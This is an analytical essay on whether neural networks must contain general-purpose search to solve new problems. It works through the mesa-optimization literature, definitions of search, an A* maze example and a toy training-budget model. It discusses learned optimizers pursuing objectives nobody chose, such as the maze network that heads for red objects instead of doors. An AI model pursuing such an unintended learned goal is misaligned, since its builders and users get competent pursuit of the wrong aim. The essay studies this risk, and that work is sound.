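# Does solving new problems require general-purpose search inside a neural network?

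## The claim and where it comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, usually by gradient descent. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Each use of the network is a forward pass, in which numbers pass through a fixed series of layers and come out as a label, a chess move or the next fragment of a word. The network's policy is its overall mapping from situations to actions.

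Training constrains a network's behavior but leaves open how the network computes it. Networks that work very differently inside can behave alike on every training example. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their builders intend, disagree about how a network would have to work to solve problems unlike any it met in training. Some argue that it must run something like a search internally. Others think that a large enough collection of learned rules would be sufficient.

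A driver who goes from home to the office every morning knows the route by heart: left at the church, straight on past the school, right at the second traffic light. Each of these is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of a situation directly to an action without comparing alternatives. Heuristics are fast, and hers work as long as the streets don't change. If the bridge on her route closes and she has a map, she can search by tracing several detours, comparing them and taking the shortest. This takes a few minutes that the memorized route didn't require. But the same procedure can also get her to a hospital across town or a hotel in a city she has never visited if she changes the destination. Researchers call such a procedure retargetable.

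A system that searches and one that relies on heuristics can behave the same way in familiar situations, so the difference lies in what happens inside them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because its designer searched for a tool that would keep water in the bottle but the cap itself does no searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights, and they name it the base optimizer. It can produce a network made purely of heuristics, which, like the cap, results from a search but does not search. If the trained network does fit the definition, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek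 word they give as the opposite of "meta".

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the argument for search runs like this:

1. The world keeps posing problems unlike those in training.
2. A stock of heuristics cannot cover the combinations of circumstances that never occurred in training.
3. So success on such problems must come from computation fitted to the problem when it arrives.
4. Computation that does this across many kinds of problem is general-purpose search.
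5. That search takes place inside the network.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Ten streets that can each be open or closed give 1,024 states of the town, and twenty give more than a million, so the driver cannot memorize a route for each. Yet the single rule "if the next street is closed, turn right and try again" handles many of them. Similarly, a pocket calculator correctly adds pairs of numbers that nobody has ever typed in, using one fixed procedure and no search. A large number of unseen cases therefore proves little by itself. Step 2 holds only if the unseen cases require different handling and the rules a network has already learned do not combine to produce that handling on their own.

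The wording of step 4 follows John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth 2022), which defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. This definition is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' because it does not require the process to score candidates against one another. It also allows a system to satisfy step 3 but not step 4. For example, a car's satellite navigator fits its computation to each trip, which satisfies step 3, but it can only find routes, so it arguably fails step 4.

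Step 5 can fail even where the other four hold. In the strongest chess and Go programs of 2019, programmers wrote the tree search by hand, and the network's evaluations guided it. The whole system searched, but the network itself could have contained only heuristics. A similar difficulty arises when a language model writes out intermediate steps and takes them as input, because the computation then spans many forward passes and depends on text outside the weights.

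### Required, favored, or merely helpful

People draw conclusions of different strengths from these steps. The strongest is that search is *required*, meaning that no network without it could do well on sufficiently new problems. A weaker conclusion is that training *favors* search, meaning that the base optimizer tends to find networks that contain it even though networks without it could also do well on these problems. The weakest is that search *helps*, meaning that a network would perform better with it, whether or not training produces such networks.

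Different evidence bears on each of the three claims. One capable network shown to contain no search would refute the claim that search is required, but not the other two. Showing that training favors search requires an argument about gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps and may never reach a design that helps only once most of its parts are in place. In a comment on Wentworth's post, jacob_cannell argues that training looks through the space of possible circuits, that this space includes general search algorithms, and that such algorithms are often useful, so it is "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems will have them. Apart from the word "sufficiently", the argument doesn't address whether gradient descent can reach those algorithms.

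### Who holds which claim

Hubinger and colleagues mostly argue that training favors search on some tasks, not that search is required. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a network that searches. When an environment is so varied that most situations are new, a network that searches can fit its action to the situation immediately, while gradient descent can correct a bad heuristic only after the network has used it. They support this with a toy model in which training divides limited optimization effort between tuning responses and building a searcher, and they conclude that varied environments push training towards mesa-optimization. They come close to saying that search is required only for games like chess, where a network that learned to play well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, given reasonable limits on computation. They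 thought many networks of their day were likely to be bundles of highly tuned heuristics instead, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it.

Evan Hubinger made a claim of the same strength in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research. He expected training to produce search because search generalizes well and is simple to describe, but he said this would certainly not always happen. He guessed that most networks of the time lacked it, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level and which he thought relied mainly on heuristics. If he was right, playing a complex, fast-moving game that well did not require much search. But he said nobody could yet look inside such models to check.

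Wentworth's August 2022 post begins with a disagreement over the word "search". Several people who doubted that networks would learn to search were picturing a crude loop that generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones, and they reasonably concluded that training would not select anything so wasteful. Wentworth answers with the example of a person planning a trip to the grocery store. The person starts from the tightest constraint, a free slot in the calendar, then picks a store near wherever they will be, then notices that the frozen food has to get home quickly. They never list complete plans. Search of this sort can be efficient, and Wentworth thinks that training favors compact solutions that work across varied problems. He therefore expects trained systems to contain such search, provided that the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varies enough. The post changed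 the mind of at least one opponent, Ivan Vendrov, who had published an argument that gradient descent does *not* select for inner search. Vendrov replied that he now leaned substantially towards expecting it, although he still rejected the argument from compactness.

Wentworth had attributed the push towards generality to a bias in training towards compact solutions. In the highest-scoring comment under the post, Thane Ruthenis thought this left out the main reason, which is that agents often face circumstances unlike any they have met, for which they could not have memorized correct responses "or even near-correct responses". Where failure is fatal, Ruthenis argued, this creates a direct pressure towards generality rather than a bias. The pressure is stronger for agents that have to survive in whole environments unlike their earlier ones, and Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose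 that way. Wentworth replied that the point was important and had been missing from the post.

This argument is better than the one from compactness in one respect, because it doesn't rely on a theory of which networks gradient descent finds simple. But it depends heavily on the phrase about near-correct responses. If a blend of familiar responses is close enough to survive on, the pressure goes away. Ruthenis also remarks that machine learning already does something similar, because training does not repeat its examples. This comparison seems weaker, because a fresh example of a familiar kind is new to the network without being off-distribution (outside the range that training covered), and good heuristics may handle it well. How much pressure training exerts then depends on how different its fresh examples are.

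In a longer post, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that general-purpose search is required. The post imagines a network that learns to play platform games. At first it holds fixed rules, such as jumping when a projectile comes and moving right if the goal is to the right. If the height of a jump changes from level to level, the network can learn to measure it and adjust its rules by a known formula, and Ruthenis grants that this needs no search. But abilities can also combine. Suppose that in some levels the jump button also fires a shot, and that levels contain vases the player must not break. The network can't just add the rule for shooting to the rule for jumping, because the player must now avoid jumping near a vase. With enough abilities, there are too many combinations to memorize. The network then has to revise its rules in ways nobody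 worked out beforehand, and Ruthenis argues that it can do so only if it contains some standard of success to guide the revisions. That standard, together with the process that revises the rules to meet it, makes the network a mesa-optimizer.

This passage comes closest to stating all five steps, and it claims that inner optimization "is necessary for universality". Ruthenis labels the post highly speculative and says that much of it is probably wrong, but considers this claim one of the more plausible parts. The argument is weakest where it moves from "too many to memorize" to "needs an inner standard of success". A network might have one rule about vases and another about shots, and the two together could prevent the jump without any standard of success. Whether learned rules combine that well is an empirical question that the platform game story does not answer.

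Ruthenis makes a similar argument in a later post, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. An agent's world is too big to fit in its mind, so the agent has to model it through summaries. These summaries obey rules of their own (people do not behave like the particles they consist of), and the agent can never know in advance what rules the next one will follow. General capability therefore "seems necessary" for any agent. Ruthenis held that language models of that period lacked it. They could solve an equation whose variable was named with a nonsense word, but Ruthenis attributed this to slots for names and values that training had already built, and called it interpolation. In *A Bear Case*, from 2025, Ruthenis expected that no known avenue of progress would lead to artificial general intelligence. Ruthenis thus also uses the claim of necessity as a forecast. If a language model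 solves a problem that is new in the relevant sense, either it contains the general machinery after all or the machinery was never required.

A strong form also appears in Gillen and Barnett's January 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, which concerns AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They write that such a system cannot have memorized a strategy for every obstacle, because there could be arbitrarily many obstacles, and "therefore, it must be capable of calculating strategies on-the-fly". This presents steps 1 to 3 as necessary, but they do not argue for the remaining steps. They conclude that the system will behave as if it were choosing actions for their outcomes, and they expect its internals to be a mess, as those of humans are. They add that the system needs some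 way to recognize which actions lead to success, which is close to an internal objective, but they don't say what form one would take.

Gillen and Barnett's "arbitrarily many" is open to the pocket calculator objection, but they also argue that working out strategies in advance for every possible obstacle would take a huge amount of computation. Waiting and computing responses only to the obstacles that turn up would take less overall. They compare this with the reasoning in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the 2019 paper's second section. Because this argument is about saving computation, it is better support for the claim that general-purpose search is favored than for the claim that it is required.

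### Why it matters

If the five steps hold, highly capable networks are likely to be mesa-optimizers, which pursue whatever objective training left in them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, so training does not favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network may skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. Heuristics can also fail in new places, but a network that searches could find effective new ways to reach a goal nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues consider it a reasonable but unproven assumption that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective. Developers' options depend on how strong the claim is. If training only favors search, they might be able to avoid it,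 for instance by limiting each system to a narrow range of tasks or penalizing long computations. If search is required, they cannot avoid it in any system meant to solve new problems. Ruthenis takes this view, saying that a network somehow kept from learning an inner optimizer would be too limited or too costly to be worth having.

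## What "search" and "new problem" can mean

According to step 4, any computation that handles many kinds of new problem is general-purpose search. The strength of this claim depends on what "search" means. Alignment researchers have used the word in at least four ways, sometimes arguing for several rounds before noticing that they meant different things. The word "new" is similarly ambiguous in steps 1 and 2.

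### Four definitions

For Hubinger and colleagues, search means going through candidates for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system.

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), replied that this covers only one of two things people call optimization. In selection, a process generates a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, and only the final choice counts. In control, there is a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile cannot try several courses and keep the best, so it corrects its course in flight, probably by formula and perhaps with a simple model of the target's motion. Demski points out that such a missile would have no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it works out how to reach its target. Controllers can also contain selection, as when a chess program gets one try at each game but chooses each move by examining many.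 Demski tried several criteria for separating the two, such as whether one choice changes the value of later ones, and found exceptions to each.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" to mean selection, in which a process evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. Vendrov added this clarification to the post after an exchange in the comments with Wentworth, who had meant something else by the word.

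Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal, and its output, a good plan. In this definition, evaluating consequences is only a way for an observer to check whether the process works, by seeing how well its plan does.

In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Oliver Sourbut divides a decision into proposing candidates, promoting or demoting them by some criterion, and acting on the outcome. Sourbut calls a process that only ever has one candidate a reaction. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Sourbut found Wentworth's definition slightly too general and reserved "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals.

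### Six test cases

Six systems show how the definitions differ. A lookup table stores one answer for each problem and retrieves it. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off. Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, adds and subtracts multiples of the equations until each one gives the value of a single unknown. A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest route through a network of points. The other two are gradient descent and Wentworth's example of a person planning a trip to the grocery store. In the table, a dagger marks a verdict that the definition's author gave. The other verdicts come from applying the definition.

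| System | Hubinger and colleagues | Vendrov | Wentworth | Sourbut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | Only if it covers many kinds of problem | No |
| Thermostat | No | No† | No | No† |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No† | Unclear | No |
| A* | Yes | Yes† | Yes† | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes† | Yes† | Yes† | No† |
| Person planning a grocery trip | Yes | Barely† | Yes† | Yes |

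All four agree only on A* and the thermostat. A* meets Wentworth's definition because its points can represent anything that changes in steps, such as places, positions in a puzzle or stages of an assembly job, whereas a car's navigator represents only roads. Rubi Hudson remarks in *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) that even the thermostat could be described as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

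People disagree about whether gradient descent is search partly because some look at the whole run and others at a single step. Vendrov looks at the whole run, which typically evaluates the objective on millions of candidates before returning an answer. Sourbut looks at a single step, which calculates a promising direction and moves that way. Each step considers only one proposal, so Sourbut treats it as a reaction and the run as a long series of reactions. Sourbut classes natural selection as deliberation because it tries out many variants. Yet gradient descent gets comparable results with far fewer resources, because its proposals are much better. If Sourbut's description is right, a process can be very good at finding solutions without weighing alternatives at any point.

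Sourbut's account is also broader than one might expect. Game-playing networks that score each available action and take one qualify "in a very basic way", and Sourbut allows that one could say the same of a classifier that picks one label. A language model scores every possible next piece of text, so it would qualify too, even if all the scores came from heuristics.

The disagreement about the grocery trip matters most, because people are the standard example of a system that solves new problems. Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as optimizers. Vendrov calls human problem solving "not very search-like", since people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Sourbut's comment under Wentworth's post suggests why the case is hard to settle. A practiced planner may think of one good option, check it and go ahead. The planner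 would have thought of others if the check had failed, but an observer couldn't tell that from this one decision.

### A maze, with and without walls

A* shows how a search can find a good plan without listing whole plans and testing each one.

Suppose the exit of a maze lies 8 meters due east of the entrance. Three corridors leave the entrance. One runs 5 meters east to a point P, one runs 6 meters north to Q, and one runs 7 meters west to R. P is a dead end, with a wall between it and the exit. A corridor runs 8 meters east from Q to T, and another runs 6 meters south from T to the exit. R leads to a tangle of further corridors.

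If a maze had no walls, the shortest way to the exit from any point would be a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate from the point's position. A* uses these lengths to guide its search of the real maze. It scores each partial route by adding the distance walked so far to the straight-line distance that remains, and it always extends the route with the lowest total.

| Route so far | Walked (m) | Straight line to exit (m) | Total (m) |
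|---|---|---|---|
| East to P | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| North to Q | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| West to R | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| North to Q, east to T | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| North to Q, east to T, south to the exit | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A* tries P first and runs into the wall. Q has the next lowest total, and extending that route to T gives a total of 20, still below the 22 for R. The route through T reaches the exit with a full length of 20 meters, and the program can stop. No corridor is shorter than a straight line, so any route through R must be at least 22 meters long. The program has therefore ruled out the tangle to the west without exploring it. An unguided search that always extended the shortest route so far would have explored up to 13 meters beyond R before it reached the exit.

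The straight-line distance is a heuristic, and it was wrong about P. The search recovered because it had kept the other routes in reserve.

Wentworth generalizes from this kind of example to problem relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide. The grocery planner does this by looking only at the calendar first. Each heuristic is specialized (straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate), but the method that produces the heuristics works on many kinds of problem. Wentworth uses this to answer the objection that efficient search needs heuristics and heuristics are never general.

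One commenter on the post, Leon Lang, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. The objection has some force, because dropping the walls gave a useful guide but dropping the exit's position would not have. A solver therefore needs a way to choose what to drop, which in a network would probably be a learned heuristic.

### New goals and smaller goals

If the exit moves to R, the straight-line distances become 12 meters from P, about 9.2 from Q and zero from R. The totals are then 17, about 15.2 and 7, so A* goes west at once. A* is retargetable, like the driver's search of her map, because it needs only the new position of the exit. A network that had learned "go north at the entrance" from the old maze would go the wrong way.

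The guide still worked after the exit moved because it depends on the building more than on the exit. Wentworth thinks this is typical, because an environment imposes the same few constraints on almost everything anyone does in it. If free time is scarce, choosing a time slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a vacation or a workout. For someone with plenty of time, it would be a poor heuristic for all three. Similarly, straight-line distance would mislead a search in a spiral maze wherever the exit was.

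Retargetability also helps a search whose final goal never changes. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland. A search that accepts any start and destination can solve these smaller routing problems by calling itself with different inputs. Wentworth therefore expects retargetable search to help systems that break problems into parts, even if their builders cared about only one goal.

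Breaking a problem up also accounts for most of the saving in computation. Six decisions with ten options each make a million complete plans, but if the planner can settle the decisions one at a time, it only has to consider sixty options. Lang asked whether a computer that lists the open grocery stores still runs through all the stores internally. Wentworth replied that generating and testing is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. So selection may still occur inside a general-purpose search, but it could be brief and hard to spot.

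Computer scientists studied this trade-off decades ago. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich start from the crudest method, in which one part of a program generates candidates and another tests them. To solve x + 3 = 10, such a program tries integers until one fits. Algebra can move the knowledge from the test into the generator, which then produces only 7 and leaves nothing to check. This makes the program more powerful but less flexible, because swapping in a new test no longer lets it solve a very different equation. Bennett and Dietterich derived several familiar methods from the crude one in this way, including heuristic search, although some derivations needed other changes.

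A* falls between these extremes, because the straight-line guide builds part of the test into the choice of routes, but the program still has to discover the walls. Gauss-Jordan elimination is close to the extreme where the whole test is built in. As a search improves, it tends to look less like selection. Problem relaxation partly avoids the loss of flexibility, because a system that can construct a guide for each new problem doesn't depend on improvements someone made in advance for one problem.

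### Is step 4 true by definition?

On Wentworth's definition, step 4 is close to a tautology. Step 3 already supplies computation fitted to the problem at hand. If that computation succeeds across many kinds of problem, it takes in a wide range of problems and returns good plans, which is all the definition requires. But then learning that a network contains general-purpose search tells us little more than that the network is good at many things. The network might compare candidates, calculate answers directly, or use amortized optimization, in which it has learned from an enormous number of solved cases a function that maps each problem straight to its solution.

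On the narrower definitions, step 4 is a claim about mechanism, and it may be false. If solving many kinds of new problem requires selection, then a capable network contains candidates and some way of scoring them, and researchers could look for both. But if Vendrov is right about how few possibilities people evaluate, then people, the best-known solvers of new problems, hardly use selection. A defender can answer that people make the comparisons unconsciously, in the small subproblems that Wentworth described, which is plausible but needs evidence.

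Someone might prove the broad claim and then mistakenly draw the narrow conclusion. Mesa-optimizers are a worry because they might pursue an objective nobody chose, but a network could meet Wentworth's definition without representing an objective.

An exchange under Vendrov's post shows how easily this happens. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Vendrov expected that the network alone was not searching, though it had learned to imitate the results of the tree search. Another commenter said it definitely was, then wondered whether they had different definitions of search. Vendrov agreed that they probably did. Neither had offered evidence about what happens inside the network.

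When a commenter complained that the definition seemed to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving problems, Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, because search is about *general* problem solving. This excludes the thermostat and any small table. Gauss-Jordan elimination is harder to exclude, because it solves infinitely many systems of linear equations, and engineers reduce problems about circuits and bridges to such systems. One can exclude it by calling linear equations a single kind of problem, but then finding a route through a network of points might be a single kind of problem too. Sourbut had raised the same difficulty about a related method, matrix inversion for fitting a line to data, and preferred to call it a powerful heuristic.

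A collection of specialists is a more damaging case. Imagine a thousand methods, each good for a few problems, and a rule that picks the right one. Wentworth's reply excludes each method on its own, but the whole collection still counts as search because it takes in problems from a wide range and returns good plans. Skeptics think a trained network is roughly such a collection, so a definition that counts it as search cannot help decide between their hypothesis and the alternative. One could also require the system to handle kinds of problem that none of the specialists covers, but then the definition depends on what makes a problem new.

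Retargetability gives Wentworth's definition more content than its critics allow. If one part of a network accepts a goal and the rest serves whatever goal is there, that is a fact about the network's internal structure, and researchers could test it by swapping the goal and seeing whether competent behavior follows. This still would not show that the network compares candidates, since turning a thermostat's dial also gives it a new goal. But for the worry about objectives nobody chose, whether goals can be swapped may matter more than whether the network compares anything, because a network that competently pursues whatever goal it holds is dangerous with the wrong goal, however it plans.

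### What learned search would look like

Even researchers who agree on a definition may not know what to look for. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) tried to work out how search would appear inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and reported that they were still confused. Their examples of search were mostly human-written algorithms. Some cases, such as natural selection and gradient descent, were disputed, which they took as a sign that the concept is unclear.

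One of their suggestions is to ask what narrows down the candidate solutions. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimization, so settling twenty yes-or-no choices, which allow about a million combinations, takes 20 bits. Comparing candidates can supply some of those bits, and a better representation of the problem can supply many of them before any comparison starts, by leaving out most of the bad options. But narrowing alone is not search. An image classifier also reduces a vast number of possible pictures to one label, and few people would say it searches in the worrying sense.

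The candidates in a search may be something other than solutions. A chess player may look for threats, because any winning plan has to deal with them. A network that did the same would hold a list of threats rather than moves, and a researcher looking for moves under consideration would find none. The goal could be just as hard to recognize. In A*, the goal is a position on the map and is easy to find in the code. But NicholasKees and janus say nobody knows what form a goal would take in a learned search, or how it would steer the rest of the computation.

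The transformer architecture also constrains search. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a forward pass has a fixed number of serial steps and no layer can run twice. If a search needs to evaluate candidates at several stages, the network has to learn the evaluation separately for each one. Whether gradient descent would select for this duplication is a separate question. NicholasKees and janus also note that transformers seem to form a rough answer in early layers and refine it later. They speculate that a learned search might alternate between using draft answers to find constraints and using constraints to improve the draft.

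Hudson tried to write a definition that covered all of this, but judged it useless because it was too broad to help anyone know what to look for. Hudson also argues that a network with a limited number of steps can only approximate a search, and has to build the approximation from heuristics. On this view, a network that searches and one that doesn't may contain similar parts, arranged differently. Hudson suggests looking instead for the parts of a search, such as scoring or eliminating options, which are easier to define. But a network could score options without searching, so finding one part would be weaker evidence of search than Hudson hopes.

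A definition tied to one environment can be workable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Earlier definitions of planning required an explicit world model, a component that predicts the results of actions, and this network had none. They therefore defined a network as planning if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and its plans influence its actions. Experiments can check each criterion. But a network that plays only Sokoban can meet all three, so meeting them shows planning without settling whether the network does general-purpose search.

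### Three grades of "new"

Sokoban can also illustrate three meanings of "new problem". A *new instance* is an unseen case of a familiar kind. Bush and colleagues trained their network on one set of levels and also ran it on levels from a separate set, with different layouts but the same kinds of walls, boxes and targets. A *new combination* is an unseen mix of familiar parts. For example, a network trained on levels with four boxes in open rooms and levels with one box in narrow corridors might be given a level with four boxes in narrow corridors. *New rules* introduce parts or goals absent from training, such as boxes that slide until they hit something, or a requirement to line the boxes up along a wall. Ruthenis suggests a similar division in a comment under Wentworth's post.

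The fact that a problem instance is new gives little reason to think that solving it requires search, since a calculator handles new sums without any. Sokoban is different because a single bad push can make a level unsolvable, and nobody knows a method for solving all levels that stays fast as they grow. If a network needs search to solve unseen levels, it is because the puzzle has few shortcuts. The levels' novelty matters only because it prevents the network from memorizing them. Vendrov generally doubts that gradient descent produces search, but makes an exception for settings of this kind, such as randomized mazes with few regularities to exploit.

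The case for search depends more on new combinations, such as the jumps, shots and vases in Ruthenis's platform game. The need for search there depends on whether learned rules combine smoothly or interact in ways that no individual rule covers.

Stored responses help least when the rules are new, but general-purpose search isn't enough either. Wentworth says that such search doesn't include gathering information or building models. A planner that believes boxes stop after one square will plan badly in a level where they slide, however well it searches, until it learns the new rule. The argument that new problems require search is probably most convincing when the goal is new but the rules are the same, because the planner's model of the boxes is still correct and only the target has changed.

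Steps 1 and 2 are also strongest for different grades. Step 1, that new problems keep arising, is plainly true of new instances, but step 2 is weakest for those. Step 2 is most plausible for new rules, but a network might rarely meet them, and someone would have to show that they come up often enough to matter.

It is not always clear which grade a problem belongs to. NicholasKees and janus describe a well-known finding that chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose this advantage when the pieces stand at random. The masters see groups of pieces as single units. A random board is a new instance when described piece by piece, with familiar pieces on familiar squares, but in the masters' units it is mostly made of parts they have never seen. These results concern memory, so they don't show how well masters would play from such positions. But they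 suggest that whether a problem is new depends on what the solver has learned to treat as a part.

The word "new" raises the same problem as the broad definition of search. If a "new" problem is one that learned rules and their combinations cannot handle, step 2 is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether the world actually poses such problems (step 1). If "new" means only "absent from the training data", step 1 is obvious but step 2 is in doubt. Someone who classifies problems after seeing the results can always protect the argument by saying that any problem solved by a network without search was not really new. To prevent this, researchers have to define what counts as a familiar part before they test the network.

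## The diversity argument and its arithmetic

Step 2 is the claim that heuristics cannot cover unseen combinations of circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues express a version of this claim arithmetically, using a toy model in which training divides a limited budget between heuristics and a searcher. The result depends heavily on what the instances in the environment have in common.

### A budget for training

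The budget is measured in bits of optimization, each of which halves the set of remaining possibilities. One reader of the forum version by Hubinger and colleagues asked what set gradient descent halves. A reply suggested looking at the share of all possible weight settings that would perform at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 would, training has supplied ten bits. The model's premise is that any level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the network as it runs.

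The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of instances in the environment, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the number of bits that the base optimizer applies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network adds in each instance by searching.
- f(x) is the number of bits that the base optimizer must spend to find a network capable of adding x.

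The rest of the budget, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics. No heuristic helps with more than one instance, so training has to split this amount N ways. The searcher works on whichever instance turns up, so every instance gets all of x. The total for each instance is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P. A bit of tuning improves one instance, while a bit of search improves all N. It therefore pays to buy more search as long as the next bit of it costs less than N bits.

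Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x², so that each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The best x is N/2, up to a limit of 100, where the searcher uses the whole budget.

| N | Best x | Tuning bits per instance | Search bits per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
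| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 20 instances, the searcher improves the total by 1 percent. With 200, it doubles the total, and training allocates nothing to heuristics. With more than 200 instances, the total stays at 100 bits, whereas heuristics alone would supply only 10 bits each for 1,000 instances.

In this example, training favors at least a little search at every N, but whether search is required depends on how many bits an instance needs. If each instance needs 80 bits, heuristics alone suffice for up to 125 instances. A budget a hundred times larger would raise that limit to 12,500. Search would also supply a smaller share of the bits at N = 200, because the best x would still be 100 but heuristics would supply another 4,950 bits. The conclusion that diversity leads to search therefore holds for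 a fixed budget. If developers train for longer as they make the training data more varied, the outcome depends on whether the budget or the variety grows faster.

The choice of x² also means the first bit of search takes very few bits. A real searcher probably needs several working parts before it is useful. If those parts take 1,000 bits on top of x², search has no net benefit until there are 64 instances. The model leaves out whether gradient descent could assemble the parts at all.

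Hubinger and colleagues note that x must have a ceiling, because a network has limited computation available when it runs. Suppose the ceiling is 10 bits. With 2,000 instances, search then supplies 10 of just under 15 bits. That is most of the total, as the model predicts for large N, but each instance needs 80 bits, so the network fails even though it contains search.

They illustrate this with evolution, which has to spread its tuning over the enormous variety of situations in nature. The policies it tuned directly, such as those of plants, had to be simple, while animals with nervous systems can adapt their behavior to each situation. This agrees with the model but is weak evidence for it, since plants stay in one place and so have less use for quick decisions.

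### When instances share pieces

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Some problems nearly satisfy it. A commenter on the forum version proposed a game in which a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and a cryptographic function then scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first bit of the scrambled string decides who wins. Similar strings scramble to unrelated results, so experience with one position is almost no help with the next, and the obvious way to play well is to compute what each choice leads to. The commenter's opponent, who had claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, accepted the exception and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

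Another reader thought the model's prediction had already failed in practice. Developers train a network on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks, and the broad training becomes more worthwhile the more tasks they have in mind. The reader suggested that the model is wrong here because the tasks don't require completely distinct policies. GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text.

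The model can accommodate shared policies. Imagine a delivery company whose jobs vary in six respects: weather, vehicle, cargo, road, time of day and type of customer. If each has ten options, there are a million different jobs but only 60 options in total, such as snow or fragile cargo. Suppose training tunes one rule for each option, and the bits from different rules add up. Each rule gets a sixtieth of the tuning budget and each job uses six rules, so each job draws on a tenth of the budget, as it would if N were 10. With P and f(x) as before, the best x is 5, and heuristics supply 997.5 of 1,002.5 bits. If the million jobs had needed distinct policies, search would have supplied all the bits, and each job would have received only 100.

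A seventh respect with ten options would make ten million jobs, but the effective N would still be 10, because each job would use seven of the 70 rules. Each rule would get about 142 bits of tuning instead of 166. The budget needed to keep every rule equally good therefore grows in proportion to the number of respects, while the number of jobs grows exponentially.

This version assumes that training includes every option often enough to tune its rule, and that the network can detect which pieces a new job contains. It also assumes that the bits add up, which they won't if the rules for snow and for darkness both amount to "drive slowly". The original model makes the same assumption about tuning and search. If both rule out the same bad options, the total is less than their sum. Most importantly, this version assumes that combining the pieces takes no extra work. A good rule for snow and a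 good rule for heavy trucks may still give a bad answer for a heavy truck in snow.

Interactions of this kind can push the result back towards search. Suppose that rules for single pieces were useless and training had to tune a rule for every pair of pieces, or for every set of three. The same calculation then gives:

| What each rule covers | Rules to tune | Rules used per job | N acts as | Tuning bits | Search bits |
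|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 60 | 6 | 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| Two pieces | 1,500 | 15 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Three pieces | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| The whole job | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 |

Every row has a million jobs. The rows differ in how many features the network has to consider jointly, and that number determines whether search contributes almost nothing or everything. Real environments are probably mixtures in which rules for single pieces usually work but some combinations are exceptions, such as the jump near a vase in Ruthenis's platform game. Tuning rules for a few dozen exceptions would use little of the budget. The budget argument would favor search in these environments only if the exceptions were so numerous and irregular that tuning a rule for each would use more of the budget than building a searcher.

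### What counts as an instance, and what search costs

Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition of N is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. One environment might always have the same large features but random details. Another might have two kinds of situation, with little variation within each kind. They say it is unclear which has the larger N. They therefore hold diversity constant at every level but one and consider what happens as it changes at that level.

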